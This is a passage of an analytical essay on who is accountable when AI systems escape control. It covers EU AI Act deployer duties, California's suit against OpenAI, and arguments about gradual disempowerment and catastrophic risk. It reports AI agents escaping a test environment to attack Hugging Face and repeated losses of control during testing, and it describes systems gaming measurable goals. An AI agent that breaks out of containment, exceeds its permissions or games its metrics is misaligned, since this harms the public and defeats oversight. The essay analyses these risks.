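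The majority's reasoning suits programs whose rules someone has written. *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* considers systems that may respond differently to the same input, but the reasoning is also hard to apply to some deterministic systems. A frozen neural network always gives the same answer to the same input, but nobody wrote its rules. If such a network had offered the 10-bitcoin price, no programmer would have chosen that number, and it would be hard to say what any programmer had known about it.

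If a court considered only what a firm had learned from testing, the firm could reduce its legal risk by testing less. Asking what the firm should have known removes some of this incentive, though a judge then has to decide how much testing is enough.

### What European law requires of deployers

The EU's AI Act tries to settle some of this in advance. It calls the firm that uses an AI system the deployer, and it places most of the deployer's duties on systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness. Under European Commission's *Article 26*, deployers must:

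- follow the supplier's instructions and monitor how the system works;
- assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority;
- suspend the system and notify the authorities if they have reason to think it presents a risk;
- report serious incidents immediately;
- keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, if they control them.

None of these duties requires the deployer to know how the system reaches its outputs. A separate article gives people affected by certain decisions a right to an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but not of the system's calculations. The requirement that overseers have authority and support partly addresses Elish's concern, but a firm could still appoint someone who approves hundreds of decisions a day and takes the blame when one goes wrong.

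Most of these duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply from August 2026, but a law called the Digital Omnibus postponed them a few days beforehand, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and Mondaq's *The AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) give these dates:

| Date | What applies from then |
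|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain practices, such as social scoring |
| 2 August 2026 | Duty to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI that generates intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for uses such as credit, recruitment and insurance pricing |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, toys and lifts |

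The last row seems to describe Matthias's cancer program, robot dog and elevator. But under the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), software meant only to improve performance or service efficiency is not a safety component, so an elevator program that only shortens waiting times would probably fall outside the high-risk rules.

The lender from earlier sections has no duties under Article 26 until December 2027. If it puts its model into service before then, the high-risk rules will apply only once the model's design changes significantly. If the lender is a bank, it can meet the monitoring duty by following the governance rules that already apply to banks.

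The Omnibus also weakened the provision that dealt most directly with understanding. Firms previously had to ensure that staff who worked with AI knew enough about it, but now they only have to take measures to support that knowledge, which is easier to prove.

### California's case against OpenAI

A California lawsuit may test how much a firm must foresee. On November 16, 2026, the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), Bonta called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had chosen to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous. He rejected the story of a rogue AI running amok. OpenAI had described the attack as evidence that capable agents can now take dangerous actions "that no human directed".

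Both descriptions could be true. Nobody at OpenAI told the agents to attack Hugging Face, and perhaps nobody could have predicted the target or the method. But someone could have foreseen that agents with strong hacking skills might escape from a weak enclosure. If the court requires only this general foresight, Matthias's argument will not help a developer much, because its premise about prediction concerns particular actions.

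OpenAI's own statements may make the state's case easier. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that Bonta cited nearly a decade of the company's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks and accused it of missing or ignoring signs that agents had already escaped. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. These were incidents the company reported itself, not confirmed attacks, but each one made the next easier to foresee.

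The state argues that the testing was a public nuisance and that OpenAI misled people about its safety. It seeks penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents once against each of the two named OpenAI entities, the penalties would total only $400,000, though it could count violations in other ways. An order to change how the company tests its models or to give up profits would matter far more.

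According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. That may be a fair objection to the state's choice of defendant, but laboratories can foresee a problem they have all identified. No court has yet ruled on the claims.

### Who benefits from talk of lost control

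Kroll suspects that firms say their systems are beyond control because it excuses them. Air Canada's argument about its chatbot fits this well. But firms may also have reasons to claim that they control their systems. Auerbach reports in *Meganets* that in 2020, during a controversy over far-right material, Facebook executives wrote an internal memo aimed at limiting the "meme" that the company could not control its systems or was too slow to spot abuse.

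Auerbach thinks the executives worried about this impression because it was true. The memo alone is weak evidence of that, since a company would also want to correct a damaging impression that was false. The blunt measures Facebook used around that time, such as limiting how many people a user could forward a link to at once, are better evidence, though they suggest that Facebook had coarse control rather than none.

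Kroll and Auerbach may both be right about the incentives, because firms speak to different audiences at different times. A company that wants to attract advertisers or avoid regulation benefits from appearing to control its systems. Once something goes wrong and lawyers are involved, it may prefer to say that nobody could have known. Elish found a similar reversal in aviation. A 1986 newspaper article about a new Airbus quoted an expert who promised that its computers would protect passengers from "any dumb moves by the pilot". After Flight 447 crashed, much of the coverage treated the pilots as responsible for saving the plane when its sensors failed.

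Statements that could damage the firm making them therefore deserve more weight. Facebook's privacy engineers were speaking to their own leadership when they said they could not tell where data went, so they were not making excuses to a court, although they may have wanted a larger budget. OpenAI's reports of lost control are credible for a similar reason. But if such reports mainly serve as evidence against the firms that make them, firms will have less reason to look for incidents or disclose them voluntarily, and regulators will have to rely more on mandatory reporting and outside inspection.

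## How far the argument reaches toward catastrophe

Courts and regulators mostly act after the harm is done, which works only if the courts, the firm's assets and most of the victims survive it. They did in every failure described so far. Knight Capital lost its independence, but the stock market opened as usual the next morning. Some writers extend the argument about lost control much further, to disasters from which people might never recover.

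A record of recoveries is weaker evidence against such disasters than it looks. Suppose each large crash has the same chance p of being unrecoverable, independently of the others. The chance that n crashes in a row all end in recovery is

(1 − p)^n

If each failure had a 45% chance of being unrecoverable, five recoveries in a row would still happen about 5% of the time, so five recoveries cannot rule out even a very high risk. By the same standard, the 18,520 tiny crashes that Johnson's group counted would put that chance below about 1 in 6,000, but only if tiny crashes are representative of large ones. The record also could not include a failure that destroyed everyone who kept it.

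Small failures may make a large one less likely because people learn from them, as American regulators did when they introduced trading pauses for individual shares after 2010. But small failures may also make a large one more likely. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a gradual loss of control in which minor disruptions weaken a system's resilience until a critical event sets off a catastrophe. Counting how often markets recovered doesn't show which effect is stronger, so it is more useful to ask why they recovered and whether the same reasons would apply elsewhere.

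### What made the markets recoverable

Four things helped in the Flash Crash. An exchange could pause trading, exchanges could cancel the worst trades, outside authorities could overrule every firm, and enough people could still judge roughly what a company was worth.

A pause works only if the system has a safe state to pause in. A power grid has none, because generators must match demand from second to second and a general shutdown is itself the disaster. On August 14, 2003, a software fault silently disabled the alarms in an Ohio utility's control room. About two hours later, a cascade of failures lasting roughly seven minutes cut power to some 50 million people in the United States and Canada. Some areas had no power for four days. Engineers could restore it partly because neighbouring grids were still running. If those had failed too, recovery would have been much harder.

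A missile strike can't be undone the way an exchange can cancel a trade. In a story by the AI researcher Andrew Critch, two countries build systems that detect an attack and retaliate automatically, and a malfunction starts a war that kills everyone. In a second version, people make the decision, but they have instructions to retaliate if the system reports an attack, so the result is the same. Human review helps only if the reviewer has some reason to doubt the system. The Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, like the buyers who returned to the market in 2010, had his own idea of what was plausible. When his warning system reported five American missiles in 1983, he judged it a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to be far larger.

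Nuclear powers also have no authority above them that could impose a pause, as an exchange can impose one on its members. An economy run largely by AI might still have regulators, but they might depend on the same software for their information. People might also lose the ability to judge a fair price if programs made most goods for other programs and no person had bought or sold anything similar for years.

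### Getting what we can measure

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, describes how people might reach such a position without any sudden crash. In the first part of *What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019), he points out that a campaign can learn to win someone's vote by trying many messages and counting which ones work. It can't learn that way to help him work out whether the candidate deserves his vote, because no quick measurement shows whether the help was good. The argument then runs:

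1. Machine learning makes easily measured goals much easier to pursue, and widens their lead over goals that are hard to measure.
2. The measures are stand-ins for what people want, and the two come apart when powerful systems pursue the measures.
3. People correct the measures at first, but the job eventually becomes too complicated for them, and they hand it to AI that pursues measures of its own.
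4. Countries that slow down fall behind economically and militarily.

People would then gradually lose control over where society goes. They might never all agree that something had gone wrong, because for a while they really would be getting richer.

One of his examples is the difference between reducing reported crime and preventing crime. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best honest policing strategy cuts reports by 20%, and that one strategy in 10,000 cuts them by 60% by making crimes hard to report. A police chief who tries 20 strategies has a 0.2% chance of finding a dishonest one. Software that tries 50,000 has a 99.3% chance, and it will select the dishonest strategy because it scores better. This can happen without anyone intending it, even if the software works as specified.

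A city could respond by surveying residents about crimes they hadn't reported. Firms have made similar corrections. Facebook stopped giving weight to "angry" reactions, and OpenAI withdrew its flattering chatbot. Christiano expects such corrections to work for a while, so these cases don't count against his argument. The doubtful premise is the third, that the problems will outgrow people's ability to correct them even though people will have better tools. He gives reasons to fear this but no way to estimate when it would happen.

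The second part of Christiano's essay concerns systems that seek influence for themselves, but its point about recoverability doesn't depend on such motives. If people stop small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one that would persuade them to spend money on the larger risk. He thinks an unrecoverable failure would probably come when a war, a natural disaster or a cyberattack had already weakened society.

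### Firms that mostly trade with one another

Critch is more concerned with how firms interact. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (Critch, 2021) describes a scenario in which companies adopt software that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that don't automate lose business to those that do. The automated firms can deal with one another faster than with firms run by people, and they come to form a self-sufficient "production web" that covers materials, construction, power and manufacturing. Goods become very cheap, so courts see no harm to consumers, and countries with strict rules relax them or fall behind. By the time people agree that the web is using up land, water and air they need, they depend on it too much to stop it.

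Critch tells several versions of the story, including one in which firms automate managers first and another in which they start with engineers. All end the same way because competition drives the outcome, whichever firm or profession goes first. He compares this to a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. Shutting down one firm would therefore achieve little, since another would take its place. He also suggests that tight coupling, in Perrow's sense, may reinforce itself, because engineers often patch a tightly coupled system by coupling it more tightly.

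The argument leads to catastrophe only if three premises hold: AI can do nearly all of a firm's work, human oversight is a serious handicap, and firms and governments fail to agree on limits. The second premise depends on how much oversight slows growth. If a closely supervised firm grows by 5% a year and a less supervised competitor of the same initial size grows by 8%, the competitor is about a third larger after ten years, which leaves plenty of time to negotiate rules. If the competitor grows by 50% a year, after ten years it is about 35 times as large as the supervised firm, which by then hardly matters.

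Critics of the story question how a firm loyal to its shareholders would go wrong. It could compete just as hard and still spend its profits on what people want, and if food ran short it would presumably try to secure food. A defender can answer that loyalty comes in degrees. A board that fears slower growth may tell its automated chief executive to stop consulting it, even though every board would prefer that all the firms kept consulting their boards. Each firm then does what its board asked but serves the board's other wishes a little less well. This is plausible, but boards would have to make a great many such concessions before the planet lost its breathable air, and they would have chances to reconsider along the way.

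### When the economy no longer needs people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, give a reason why people might lose those chances. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well because people steer them deliberately, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because these institutions cannot long neglect the people they need to work, pay taxes and fight. Household spending is around 70% of American GDP, and pay for labour has been around 60% for over a century.

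If AI replaces most of that labour, the second reason disappears and the first weakens, because people without wages have less to spend and cannot usefully strike. The losses also reinforce one another. Firms that profit from automation can use the money to influence laws and public opinion, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to listen to its citizens.

The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose an economy triples from 100 to 300. If labour's share falls from 60% to 25%, total wages rise from 60 to 75. People are richer but direct much less of what the economy does, which is relative disempowerment. If the share falls to 10%, wages halve to 30 and the disempowerment becomes absolute. People might live on dividends or state payments instead, but somebody else would decide how much they got.

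Two possible counterexamples are retired people, who do little paid work and still have a lot of political influence, and Norway, which has remained a democracy although its government gets much of its revenue from oil and gas. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and Norwegians still staff its army, courts and offices. Neither case tests a society that needs hardly anyone's labour. Kulveit and colleagues likewise say that nobody has yet seen the absence of this dependence. The claim is therefore equally difficult to refute or support with evidence. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises this account and a similar one, and says that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted progress in AI.

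Unlike Yampolskiy's argument, these stories don't require a single superintelligence. They extend the intermediate version of the argument, in which each firm may control its own system but no firm controls the result. Kulveit and his co-authors say that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

### The case that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, expect far more time for correction. Their paper *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society enormously. It distinguishes between inventing a method, building useful products and adopting those products, each of which happens at its own pace. Where mistakes are dangerous, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do, because organisations and regulators change slowly. Narayanan adds in a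 set of slides that tests of a model do not show whether a product built on it is useful. A follow-up, *AGI is not a milestone*, denies that any threshold of capability would lead to sudden effects.

If they are right, Critch's firms could not hand over management within a few years, regulators would see many small failures first, and ordinary safety engineering would have time to work. Many of the measures that would have saved Knight and Citigroup, such as hard limits and a second check, also apply to AI agents. For catastrophic risks, the essay recommends resilience as the overall approach, which would mean preserving the conditions for recovery instead of trying to foresee every failure.

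The essay's case also depends on firms' own interest in control, because a system that makes expensive mistakes is a bad product. Uber gave up its self-driving unit less than three years after one of its test cars killed a pedestrian.

One objection to the essay is that slow adoption delays only the harm that comes from adoption. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an evaluation, before any hospital, bank or other customer had adopted the models. *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) gives a weaker reply, suggesting that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it has no bearing on whether the essay is right.

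A firm's interest in controlling its systems also extends only to losses it would bear. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 risk each year of a disaster that would cost society $1 trillion. The expected cost to society is $1 billion a year. But the company can lose only what it is worth, so its expected loss is $10 million a year, and it has little financial reason to spend more than that each year to remove the risk.

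OpenAI's conduct in 2026 supports both sides. The company restricted its own research after the attack. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that in August, after the company confined its Astra model to more secure environments, computing for that class of model fell by a further 59% within a week in the training work it analysed. Computing for other models rose and offset about 85% of the fall. So the company could limit a particular model, but most of the computing moved to other models.

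OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, doubts that voluntary restraint is enough. According to The Indian Express' *No one ready for smarter AI, OpenAI chief scientist warns in essay*, he wrote in September that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to continue at maximum speed for much longer. He called for mandatory safety standards that outside auditors, governments or international bodies could enforce. His view implies that OpenAI's strong commercial incentive to control its systems has not produced enough control.

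### When AI does the firm's own research

AI developers are also adopting AI much faster than the cautious industries Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. OpenAI's November 2026 update, *Research acceleration*, estimated that in October its agents independently completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

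Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in which tasks researchers give the agents. The September report adds that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks over the previous six months.

Someone has to check an agent's work to find out which 46% of the tasks it has done properly. Suppose researchers hand over 100 tasks that would take them three hours each, and redo the 54 failures from scratch. If each check takes 20 minutes, checking and redoing take about 195 hours, compared with 300 without agents. If each check takes two hours, the total is 362 hours, which is longer than doing the work without agents. Researchers in a hurry may therefore be tempted to check less. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI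 agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the agents often need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct.

People still decide what OpenAI works on and whether to scale up, pause or release a model. Researchers credited people with all the central ideas they identified in the initial training of GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent. At Anthropic, Claude led 26% of AI research and development in August, according to Infobae, but people supervised it, and none of the measured work was fully autonomous.

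Infobae also reports that the evaluator METR found Anthropic improving its models 1.9 times as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. At that pace, staff have roughly half as long to study each advance before the next one arrives, and their understanding is already partial. *OpenAI urges caution as AI development shows signs of self-improvement* (Kumari, 2026) summarises Pachocki's view that researchers grow a large model more than they design it, and may understand individual mechanisms without being able to explain the whole.

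### Whether staff still read the work

Engineers used to learn what their colleagues had built by reading the code. Osmani (2026) explains in *Agentic Code Review* that a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it, so review kept up without anyone planning for it. An agent now writes a thousand lines faster than a person can read a paragraph.

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Only 26% were very confident that they understood changes written by AI as thoroughly as those written by people, and 47% said their organisations relied on AI agents to review code the same agents had written. The survey's sponsor sells AI code review and so had an interest in finding a bottleneck. The survey measured confidence, not understanding, and engineers may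 always have been overconfident about their colleagues' code.

In Anthropic's *How the Claude Code team does code review*, Wang and two co-authors (2026) say the team aims to minimize human review time without increasing incidents or reverts, which are changes that engineers have to undo. According to @IT's Japanese summary, *「まだPRで疲弊してるの？」*, Claude writes about 90% of the team's code, and changes across the company's main code repository rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 in September. Software sorts each of the team's changes by risk. Low-risk changes, such as edits to wording, need no human approval if they pass the automatic checks. Ordinary changes need approval from one person, and the riskiest need approval from two.

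Between June and September the number of changes the team accepted more than doubled, while the share it had to revert fell by over 40%. This is good evidence that people can read less without a rise in the rate of visible errors. But if the number of changes exactly doubled and the share fell by exactly 40%, total reverts still rose by 20%. Reverts also count only faults that someone noticed. In Christiano's terms, the team has chosen a measurable goal, and it doesn't measure whether anyone understands the program. The team says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the code, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026). Weizenbaum complained of the same problem in large programs in 1972, when people had written every line.

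Having several agents review each change helps less if they share blind spots, because they may all miss the same fault. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, warns that such a failure can look just like genuine agreement to a human operator.

AI can also make a system easier to understand. Osmani uses agents to sort through incoming changes and calls them his best way to keep up with the extra code. At OpenAI, several teams had been holding sessions to help researchers with faulty experiments, but attendance fell in 2026 because agents could now troubleshoot the company's research infrastructure. An agent that can search all of a firm's code might need only minutes to answer the sort of question that Facebook's engineers said would take a significant team effort. Staff can check some of these answers easily, with a test or a machine-checked proof. They would have to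 take others on trust, and a model's explanation can be plausible but wrong.

In a later essay, *The Code Nobody Reads* (2026), Osmani accepts that people need not read every line, but he wants a person to be responsible for each decision to ship a change. That person needs to know enough to disagree with the AI agents, and firms may be training fewer people who will. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions* reports that junior staff fell from 27% to 9% of Anthropic's technical hires, and that about a third of its machine learning managers said they were hiring less because of AI. This resembles a mechanism in *Gradual Disempowerment*, in which firms stop investing in human skills they expect to automate. However, one fast-growing company is a small sample, and its remaining engineers may learn faster with an agent to question. A firm could check how much its engineers understand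 by occasionally having them diagnose a fault without the agents, as pilots practise flying by hand.
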